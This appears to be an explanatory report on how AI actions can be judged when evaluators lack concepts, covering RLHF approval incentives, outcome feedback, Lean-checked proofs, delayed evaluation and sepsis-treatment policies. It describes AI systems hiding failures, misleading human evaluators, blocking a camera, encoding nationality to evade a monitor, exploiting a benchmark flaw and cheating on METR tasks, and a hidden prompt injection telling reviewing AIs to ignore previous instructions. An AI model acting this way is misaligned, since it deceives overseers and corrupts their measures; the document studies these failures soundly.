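In all of these models, the AI finds error that already exists, but a trained system can also create it. After each round of reinforcement learning, the system produces more actions like the ones that scored well, so the next 1,000 candidates start out more overrated than the last. Many actions also affect the evaluator's opinion directly, through the explanation that accompanies them or the record they leave. Suppose a system has a fixed amount of effort, and each unit adds either 1 to the value or 3 to the error. The highest-scoring actions put all the effort into the error, and a more capable system gets a higher score without adding any value.

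This does not require a plan to deceive. One example of misalignment in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, is an AI that gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, even though the AI knows they are wrong. The paper uses "know" broadly, to include an instinctive bias instilled by training.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

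Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what approval rewards when the evaluator sees only a record of an AI's work, such as a log file. In their model the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and scores the record by the average value of the possibilities, weighted by that belief. With unlimited data, ordinary RLHF then favours the system with the highest apparent value A, whatever its true value V. Let O be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a system's work and U the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

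A = V + O − U.

If the system that looks best is not the one that is best, it has a higher A and a lower V than the best one, so its O − U must be larger. Either the evaluator overestimates it more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or the evaluator underestimates it less, which the paper calls overjustification because the system has given up real value to make a better impression. Both can happen at once. The proof assumes that the same events always leave the same record. It also assumes that evaluators choose sensibly, if noisily, given their beliefs, which the researchers describe as optimistic.

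The paper's example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software and can suppress its error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator scores a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and an installation that was never attempted 0. If the log is silent, the evaluator believes with probability p that the assistant hid a failure, so silence scores −6p on average. That beats the −5 for an honest error message whenever p is below 5/6, so approval rewards hiding failures unless the evaluator is very suspicious. If the evaluator is suspicious, however, the assistant can gain by printing long logs that nobody wants, to prove that it did the work. In small simulations, trained agents switched between such behaviours almost exactly at the predicted thresholds.

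### Evaluators who run out of time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in people. They trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one built for the task and a general one built from chatbot users' preferences. Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task, and the evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

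The models barely became more accurate, but the evaluators approved their outputs more often. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
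| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the AI was trained, evaluators in the task-specific story setting did worse than chance. Less effort does not explain the change, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and slightly more time than before on the programs.

In the programming task, evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests they wrote, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The model learned to write tangled programs that passed simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. When the researchers instead rewarded correctness, accuracy rose and the models misled evaluators much less.

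The story results are now much weaker evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never received the stories, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The code also cut the stories given to the answering model to 482 tokens (word fragments), from an average of about 5,000. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. When the researchers used a newer model and gave the full stories to both the answering model and the reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return.

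*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* re-ran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. The code for the programming task had a similar flaw, which cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the researchers write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

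The original researchers replied that many developers truncate their inputs, and that they withheld the story to imitate real evaluators, who have no time to check long documents. This is a fair reason to run the experiment, but their paper had presented the setup as standard practice, and a reader who never sees the story is a much worse judge than a hurried one. The programming result is now the better evidence that approval training can mislead people, though it comes from ten evaluators and one small model.

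### From missing time to a missing concept

Neither study tested evaluators who lacked a concept. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers about the stories, so Wen and colleagues' evaluators could presumably have found most of them with more time. Lang and colleagues' evaluator only needed to see the error message. Developers can address these problems by paying for more hours or showing complete logs.

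Part of the theory carries over because the equation A = V + O − U holds for any evaluator who gives each action a fixed score, whatever the reason for their misjudgments. The same two kinds of failure therefore follow. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) treats failing to observe something and being unable to judge it as separate problems. For example, someone can read every line of a proposed proof and still be unable to say whether it is correct. In the paper's model, the value of an action is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about it, but the evaluator scores the action using the features they believe are present.

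Lang and Forré propose working out what the evaluator believed and treating the feedback as a judgment of that. In an early experiment, people approved of a simulated robot hand because it seemed to be holding a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A designer who knew this could infer that people value grasping, and then reward real grasps. This is much harder when the evaluator lacks the concept. If an evaluator never believes that a feature is present, it adds nothing to any of their scores, so even unlimited feedback cannot show how much they would value it. This follows from Lang and Forré's general result on what feedback leaves undetermined. They suggest using large AI models to represent what evaluators believe, but have not tested the idea.

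The selection model also shows why a missing concept can be worse than random error. Suppose half the variance in value comes from qualities the evaluator understands and half, independently, from a quality that requires the concept. An evaluator who overlooks the second half picks an action worth about 2.3 from 1,000 candidates, which is still good. If they mistake that quality for a fault and subtract as much for it as they should add, as the commentators did with AlphaGo's slack moves, the action they pick is worth 0 on average. If they subtract twice as much, it is worth −1.0, or −1.5 with a million candidates. This happens even though the errors are normally distributed, with no heavy tails, and nobody is trying to persuade the evaluator. It does not contradict Majka and El-Mhamdi, because here the score was a bad guide to value before any training began.

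The experiments don't show how often real evaluators are in that position. They also don't test the hard case, in which the AI has a concept its evaluator lacks. In the story experiment, the model usually had too little of the story to know the answer, so it had no brilliant answer for the evaluators to reject. A better test would need an independent measure of success and a task on which a model can do well for reasons its evaluators would not grasp even with unlimited time. Go would be suitable. Amateurs who have never studied with an engine could score a program's moves for training, and researchers could then use KataGo to measure whether the program had become stronger or had only learned to play moves that amateurs approve of.

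## Judging the action by its result

The Go experiment would be worth running because a finished game has a result that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. Outcome feedback, or scoring an action by what happened afterwards, seems the obvious remedy when people lack the concept behind an action, since AlphaGo's wins persuaded most professionals to accept move 37.

Judging an action by its result is harder outside Go, according to Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind. In their view, move 37 could turn out to be very good only because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. Where the reward may not match what people want, a system can also earn a high reward with a bad strategy, by reaching a situation that the designers never imagined and where the reward is too high. A high reward is then not enough to show that a strategy nobody understands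 is good.

### Why a win was enough in Go

The rules of Go define winning, both players can count the score, and a program that can only place stones cannot change the rules or the count. Some other games are less clear-cut. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time. Winning is fairly well defined there, but people also assume limits that may not be in the rules, such as a cap on actions per minute. A program that wins by giving orders faster than any human could has not shown the strategic skill that people wanted to see.

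Even in Go, a single win is weak evidence about a single move. AlphaGo played 106 moves in game two, and later analysis with KataGo found that the balance of the game hardly changed around move 37. If a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a researcher could try to detect this by playing n games from the same position with the move and n with the usual alternative, then comparing the shares of wins. Each share has a standard error of √(0.25/n), so the difference has a standard error of √(0.5/n). For a difference of 0.01 to be twice its standard error, n must be 0.5/0.005² = 20,000 games with each move.

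A Go program can settle the value of a move by playing 20,000 games from the same position, but very few decisions outside games and simulations can be repeated this way. A government, for example, can't pass the same law thousands of times from the same starting point.

### What a result must be like to replace understanding

The evaluator must be able to measure the result in concepts they already have. Yudkowsky's eleventh-century observer could score an air conditioner by how cool the room became. They would have to score a medicine by how many patients recovered, because without the concept of bacteria they could not measure how much it reduced the bacteria in a patient's blood.

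The result must also come soon enough to be useful, and the evaluator must be able to trace it to the action. Many results, such as those of treating sepsis, have several causes and come late, so the evaluator has to decide how long to wait.

The AI must also be unable to interfere with how the result is measured. Farquhar and colleagues built a toy world in which an agent pushes blocks on a grid while a camera watches. The designers wanted the agent to score with one block, but an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and then scored twice. Sometimes the thing being measured can interfere with the measurement. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with text hidden in one of its figures, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The text was an instruction for any AI system reviewing the paper to ignore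 its previous instructions and review the paper favourably. Anyone who judged the paper's quality by the AI's review would have relied on a measure that the hidden text had influenced.

Finally, the result has to include the harms that matter. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model decided on loan applications, and the applicant's nationality affected how the loan turned out. The designers did not want the model to use nationality, so a monitor searched its notes for any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to record nationality in a hidden code and got a perfect score, because the score did not count the harm of discrimination.

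People can miss a rare harm even when their measure of results includes it. If an action causes a disaster in a fraction p of its uses, the chance of seeing no disaster in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. A thousand uses without a disaster are therefore compatible with a disaster rate of about 0.3%. If each use brings 1 unit of benefit and a disaster does 1,000 units of harm, an action with that rate has an average value of 1 − 3 = −2 per use, even though all thousand uses went well.

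### Detector designs in a simulator

Some real problems come close to meeting these conditions. Gravitational waves are ripples in space, and physicists detect them by using lasers and mirrors to compare tiny changes in the lengths of two arms several kilometres long. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a physics journal in 2025), Krenn and colleagues used a program to search for new arrangements of a detector's components. It found designs that look strange to specialists but beat the best human designs in simulation. For some kinds of signal, a detector could pick up events from a volume of the universe up to 50 times larger.

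The 50-fold gain in volume requires noise to be only about 3.7 times lower. The strength of a gravitational wave is inversely proportional to distance, so a detector with k times less noise can pick up the same event k times farther away. This makes the volume it can search k³ times larger, and 3.7³ ≈ 50.

A physicist can check this claim without understanding the design. The simulator quickly calculates how much noise the detector would have at each frequency, and every specialist in the field has the concept of noise. The physicist can also remove one mirror and rerun the simulation to see what that mirror contributed. Here people lacked a concept of how the detector works, but they already had the concept they needed to score it.

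The simulator is a weaker test than the rules of Go, however. A search that tries very many designs and keeps the best also selects for the simulator's errors, just as training on approval selects for the evaluator's. Optics is one of the best-understood parts of physics, so these errors are probably small wherever the components behave as modeled. The larger doubt is about what the simulator leaves out. Engineers have to hold every mirror in position to within a tiny fraction of the wavelength of light, which may be very hard in a design with many interacting components. Rerunning a design in a second simulator would expose programming mistakes, but not a problem that both simulators leave out. Only building the hardware can expose such a problem, and nobody has built a full-scale detector from these designs.

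### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematical proof is probably the closest thing to a Go result outside games. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a theorem and its proof in such detail that a computer can check every step. The check doesn't depend on any understanding of why the proof works, so it is very useful to an evaluator who lacks a concept the proof rests on. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand an AI-written manuscript about one of their favourite problems. If the manuscript came with a Lean proof, that colleague could accept the result without understanding the argument.

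The manuscript was one of 722 that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, all written by a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, or about 156 if each family has one main result. Infobae gave the same percentage at the end of November.

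OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others. Thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* says the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. This is expected, since Lean rejects a step with the wrong sign.

Without such a check, a large share of a model's claimed proofs can be wrong even if it seldom writes a convincing but wrong proof, because the problems it fails to solve can far outnumber those it solves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly solves 350 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the other 3,650. About 37 of its 387 claimed proofs are then wrong, or 9%. If the rate is 5%, about 183 of 533 are wrong, or 34%.

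Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that OpenAI should also publish the thousands of problems that its model did not solve. He gave openness as his reason, but outsiders also need to know about these failures to estimate the share of false results. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the more than half that lack a Lean check to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about 50% of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

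There was already some evidence that confidence is a poor substitute for checking. In February 2026, an internal OpenAI model attempted the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts found a mistake in one attempt the company had been confident about, though after the review it thought at least five attempts were probably right.

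### What a checked proof leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement someone typed into it. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, leaves the human reader to judge whether that statement is the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. For example, the claim that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 1, however many terms one adds, is false, because these three terms already add up to 13/12. But if the person writing it in Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers, Lean rounds every division down. Each term becomes 0, and Lean accepts a valid proof that the sum never exceeds 1.

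Specialists know this trap, but there are many subtler ones. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a public library of unsolved problems written in Lean, invites contributors to fix "misformalisations". A Lean proof can also rest on extra assumptions that its writer declared without proof. Lean will list these on request, but a mathematician has to decide whether to accept them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* includes assumptions among the things that independent experts must still assess.

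Lean still saves people a lot of work, because reading a theorem's statement is usually much easier than following its proof. Reading the statement is easy when it uses familiar ideas, such as whole numbers. It is harder when the statement rests on a long chain of definitions, and hardest when the AI introduced some of them. The evaluator may then lack a concept needed to understand the theorem, and Lean cannot supply it. If the same system writes both the statement and the proof, and training rewards it for proofs that Lean accepts, it also has an incentive to choose statements that are easy to prove.

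People have already found one mismatch between a checked proof and its description. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper. The mismatch probably does not invalidate the solution, because Hansen thinks the Lean code does represent one, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But a mathematician who studies the paper is studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

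Outsiders had even less evidence for judging a claimed solution to the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory underlying particle physics has a sound mathematical foundation. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. Until outsiders can examine the proof, they can only defer to OpenAI and the committee.

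A proof can also be correct and match its statement but still fall short of what mathematicians hoped for. Scientific American reports that one result from OpenAI's model Astra was less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Twenty-five leading mathematicians objected more generally, in an open letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

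For most of the history of mathematics, solving a hard problem was a good proxy for understanding, because a person who solved one had nearly always understood something new and could teach it to others. An AI can solve the problem without anyone gaining that understanding, so the letter describes a measure that has become less useful even when every solution is correct. The solutions can still have practical value, since an engineer who needs a faster algorithm may not care whether anybody understands why it is faster.

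### Tests that a system can beat without doing the task

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced a system that writes code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The company said the code ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than standard software. Outsiders who ran some of the code found it much slower than claimed. One program, said to be about 150 times faster than the standard version, was about three times slower. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the test handled memory, which in a number of cases let the code avoid the check that its answers were correct.

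Everyone understood what speed and a correct answer were, but the company measured both with software that the code under test could interfere with. A separate test was enough to expose the problem. The size of the claimed gains was a warning, since specialists had spent years tuning the standard software. But an evaluator who rejected every result that looked too good would also have rejected the gravitational-wave detectors. A surprising result is evidence of a real discovery only to the extent that the evaluator can rule out a faulty test, much as a surprising move by Deep Blue was evidence of deep calculation only if observers could rule out a bug.

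Farquhar and colleagues deliberately produced a similar failure. They asked a language model to write test cases from the description of a programming task, and then a program that passes them. They rewarded the model for valid and correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime. The tests 4, 6, 8 and 9 are all correct, but a program that always answers "no" passes every one of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the model towards tests like these. Its reward rose, so someone who looked only at the reward would have thought the training had worked, but its programs did badly on a set of good tests that the researchers had kept back.

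Keeping some tests back helps only if the tests are sound and someone notices when a system gets round them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

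The range is so wide partly because of how the calculation works. METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. In a simple version, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives h = t × odds^(1/β). As an invented example, suppose β is 0.5 and a model attempts 100 tasks of 16 hours each, solving 45 honestly, failing 25 and cheating on 30.

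| How the cheating counts | Success rate | Odds of success | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 45% | 0.82 | 11 hours |
| Discarded | 64% | 1.8 | 52 hours |
| As success | 75% | 3 | 144 hours |

The three rows show the same behaviour scored under different rules, none of which is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating treats them as typical, although a model may well cheat more often on the tasks it finds hardest. Counting them as successes measures how often the model can get the test to record a pass, not how often it can solve the task. All three rules also assume that somebody recognised the cheating. If an exploit rests on a concept the reviewers don't have, they would count it as an honest success under any of the rules.

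### Whether the measure still fits

Judging by results therefore solves part of the missing-concept problem. If the conditions hold, an evaluator can find out whether an action is good by a given measure without understanding the reasons for it. This works for move 37, for a checked proof whose statement everyone can read, and, if the simulator is accurate, for the noise of a new detector. In each case the evaluator understands the goal but lacks a concept needed to understand how it was reached.

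When an AI takes an action that nobody foresaw, the result doesn't show whether the measure used to judge it is still the right one. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) discusses two ideas from psychology that help here. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, and external validity if its conclusions carry over to other subjects and situations. Burden's example is a written intelligence test that works well on people, the subjects its designers had in mind. A dog would score nothing because it cannot read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence.

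People choose a measure of an action's success because it has tracked what they want across the actions they know about, but a new kind of action can break that link. AlphaGo's move 167 did this with points on a Go board. AlphaGo won the game, so the final result could still correct that measure. With loans, code or medical treatment, people often record no result except the measure itself.

People also rely on their experience with familiar actions when they decide which harms to measure. An observer with a thermometer would give an air conditioner that leaks a poisonous gas the same score as one that doesn't leak, and would have no reason to test the air.

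An observer who knows no chemistry can still keep a caged bird in the room and watch whether it stays well. A broad measure, such as whether animals and people stay alive and well, can catch harms that nobody predicted, using only concepts the observer already has. A company could judge an AI's business plan this way by looking beyond this quarter's sales to whether its customers are still there and content five years later. Broad measures are harder to tamper with, since a system would have to affect many things at once, but they are also imprecise and slow. A bird may die for other reasons, and a slow poison may take years to show, by which time the household will have made many other changes that could explain an illness.

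## Waiting before judging

Delayed evaluation means putting off an action's score. It can help for two separate reasons. More of the consequences have happened by then, and the evaluator may have learned something in the meantime. If Yudkowsky's eleventh-century observer worries that the new air conditioner might slowly poison the household, they can run it for a year before judging it. They will find out how cool the house stays and whether anyone falls ill, and they need no physics. They could instead leave the sketch unbuilt until somebody works out how pressure relates to temperature. A better-informed evaluator could then judge the sketch without the risk of building the machine, but the house would stay hot until then, possibly for centuries.

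Go players changed their minds in the second way. Redmond changed his mind about Lee's move 78 after a day of study, and other professionals changed theirs about exchanges like move 37 after years of practice with engines.

A better-informed evaluator can judge an old action again only if somebody recorded the right details, but people record what seems relevant at the time. Hospital staff who had never heard of bacteria would have had no reason to note which surgeons washed their hands.

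### What the wait costs

Suppose a system makes 200 decisions a day and each gets its score after 90 days. By the time the first score arrives, the system has made 18,000 decisions.

The overseer then needs enough scores to notice a problem. Suppose 10% of such decisions normally fail, and a fault in the system raises this to 12%. With n scores, the failure rate has a standard error of about √(0.1 × 0.9/n), so the rise of 0.02 is twice the standard error when n = 900. Those 900 scores take another four and a half days to arrive. By then the system has made 18,900 decisions and caused 378 extra failures. With immediate scores, the overseer would have noticed after 900 decisions and 18 extra failures.

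Running the system at 10 decisions a day reduces the damage. The 900 scores then arrive by day 180, after 1,800 decisions and 36 extra failures. But if the system is good, it will have helped only one-twentieth as many people in that half year as it could have.

This arithmetic holds only if failures are small and stopping the system stops the harm. The decisions take effect before they are scored, so if one of the 18,000 causes very large, irreversible harm, an accurate score 90 days later is of little use.

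It is also harder to tell which action caused a late result. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A patient with sepsis may go through 20 rounds of treatment decisions in intensive care, and the most important result is whether they survive. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) points out that these decisions strongly affect outcomes on average, but their influence on an individual patient is "largely unknowable".

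A longer wait also gives the AI more time to influence the score by affecting the records or the people who will read them. If evaluators spend the 90 days learning from the AI, they may end up better informed or merely persuaded. The AI doesn't have to plan this, because training that rewards high scores after 90 days also rewards whatever behavior raised them. Approval based on observed outcomes can therefore bring back reward hacking.

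### Simulating the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to give evaluators hindsight without making them wait for real outcomes. When people rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation, they are partly predicting how its advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the user would probably do next and what would result. The evaluator then rates the chatbot after seeing the simulated outcome.

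The main experiment simulated an online shop. The chatbot could see a table with the price and eight features of each of three products, such as televisions. The customer had a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, but had to ask the chatbot which products met it. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

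One chatbot, built on the small model Llama-2-7b, was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirements. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When evaluators saw simulated outcomes before rating, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18.

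Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots built on another small model, Llama-3-8b. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
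|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were about equal, so they were nearly useless for telling which one had helped. This is good evidence that hindsight removes an incentive to mislead, but the conditions were easy. The people spent no real money and learned the outcome within minutes. They also lacked information rather than a concept, since everyone knows what it means for a television to have 8K resolution.

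Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because the simulation can leave out what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort it. They have some evidence for this, since true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own small model. But their argument covers only persuasion. Training still favours actions that the evaluator overrates, whether that is a simulator or a person. A simulator that learned from human behaviour is also least reliable about actions people never take. One that learned Go from human games, for example, might well have predicted that White would do well after move 37.

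They also prove a result about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. Suppose the rewards at each step lie in a range of width R, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Stopping after N steps then misstates the difference between two systems by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and about 0.05 for N = 50. The limit shrinks because the formula gives less weight to later consequences, so one that arrives 50 steps later counts for only 0.5% of its size. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance about harms that come late but matter just as much as early ones.

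### A treatment policy judged on past patients

Using hospital records also avoids the wait, because the 90 days have already passed for the patients in them. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London and its American collaborators published the AI Clinician, a system that learned from such records how to treat sepsis.

Doctors give sepsis patients intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, vasopressors, which raise it by narrowing the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that over 40% of patients die in hospital when fluids alone are not enough, and that the right balance between the two treatments is still debated. An AI might therefore find something that doctors have missed.

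*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the system's developers split the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients into four-hour blocks and sorted the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 states. Reinforcement learning then chose a dose of fluid and of vasopressor for each state, with survival at 90 days as the reward. The resulting policy, or rule for choosing treatments, used less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had.

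*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) explains that the team deliberately limited the system to actions that doctors took relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had made the choice it recommended. The AI Clinician could therefore disagree with most doctors, but it could not recommend a treatment that no doctor would choose.

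Nobody had treated patients by this policy, so the team had to estimate how patients would have fared under it. They used importance sampling, which picks out the patients whom doctors happened to treat as the policy recommends. Each patient gets a weight, which is the product over all their blocks of

(probability that the policy gives this dose) / (probability that doctors give this dose).

The policy always gives one particular dose in each state, so the top of the fraction is 1 if the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise. Suppose a patient had two blocks, and doctors in those states give the recommended dose 50% and 20% of the time. If the patient received it both times, their weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10, because they stand in for ten similar patients, nine of whom doctors treated differently. If the doctor departed from the policy even once, the weight is 0.

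By this method, the AI Clinician did better than the doctors. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, the team also found that survival was highest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones, and fell as the difference grew. Imperial College London announced the result to the public in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

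Both kinds of evidence had problems that some of the team already knew about. Three of them had co-written *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which tested these methods on a sepsis policy of the same design. Of 3,855 patients in the test data, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, the number was only 167. For 25 patients with a death rate of about 22%, the standard error is √(0.22 × 0.78/25), or 8 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be off by 16 points in either direction. The 25 were also unusual because they stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for all patients.

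One version of the method ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above the doctors' decisions, the learned policy and random doses. Only patients whom doctors left untreated match that policy, and they were less ill to begin with.

The finding about doses was just as weak. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between the actual and recommended doses and found the lowest death rate at a gap of zero. They got the same result when they replaced the recommended doses with random doses or with no treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were tiny on the scale of the plot, so almost any policy would have appeared to save lives.

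A third approach, which learns a model of how patients respond and asks it for the policy's value, was too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues gave a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, multiplied by 0.95 for each block that passed. For a death rate m and an average stay of 13 blocks, the value of a policy is roughly

0.95¹³ × (100(1 − m) − 100m).

The doctors' death rate of 21% gives about 30, and a death rate of zero gives about 51. The model estimated about 70 for the learned policy, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

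Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, challenged the AI Clinician by building their own version from 5,366 patients. They found that giving no drugs usually scored better than what doctors had done. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model trained on a small part of their data, and that the evaluation method keeps only the healthiest patients when it assesses a policy of no treatment. They thought this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's own score, since the AI Clinician often recommended vasopressors. It therefore didn't simply withhold treatment, but the patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations may still have been less ill than the rest.

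Komorowski and colleagues also reported that when they simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' decisions, their model predicted a death rate of 22.47%, against 22.5% in reality. The fit is good, but it tests the model on the practice it learned from, so it is weak evidence about what happens when patients get less fluid and more vasopressor than usual. The researchers agreed that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use, because they had tested it only on past data.

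Later work has not settled the matter. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) produced a policy that gave about as much fluid as doctors did, whereas the AI Clinician had recommended less. It too reported that deaths were mostly lower when doctors' choices were close to the policy's, so the same kind of evidence supports two policies that disagree about fluids. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still saw a "severe evaluation challenge" in the field. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a study of how such advice affects doctors, again estimated the value of the AI's treatments from past patients. It defined the best treatment for each case by experts' ratings, which can't identify a treatment that is better for reasons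 the experts don't know.

A randomised trial would test a learned policy much more directly. To detect a fall in the death rate from 22.5% to 20%, it would need about 2,200 patients in each group for the difference to be twice its standard error. The researchers would have to wait 90 days after treating the last patient.

### Early stand-ins for late results

Researchers could shorten that wait by scoring treatments on blood pressure after a few hours. Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival instead, because several trials had shown that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can lead to more deaths later. They wrote that experienced doctors warn junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be best for the patient.

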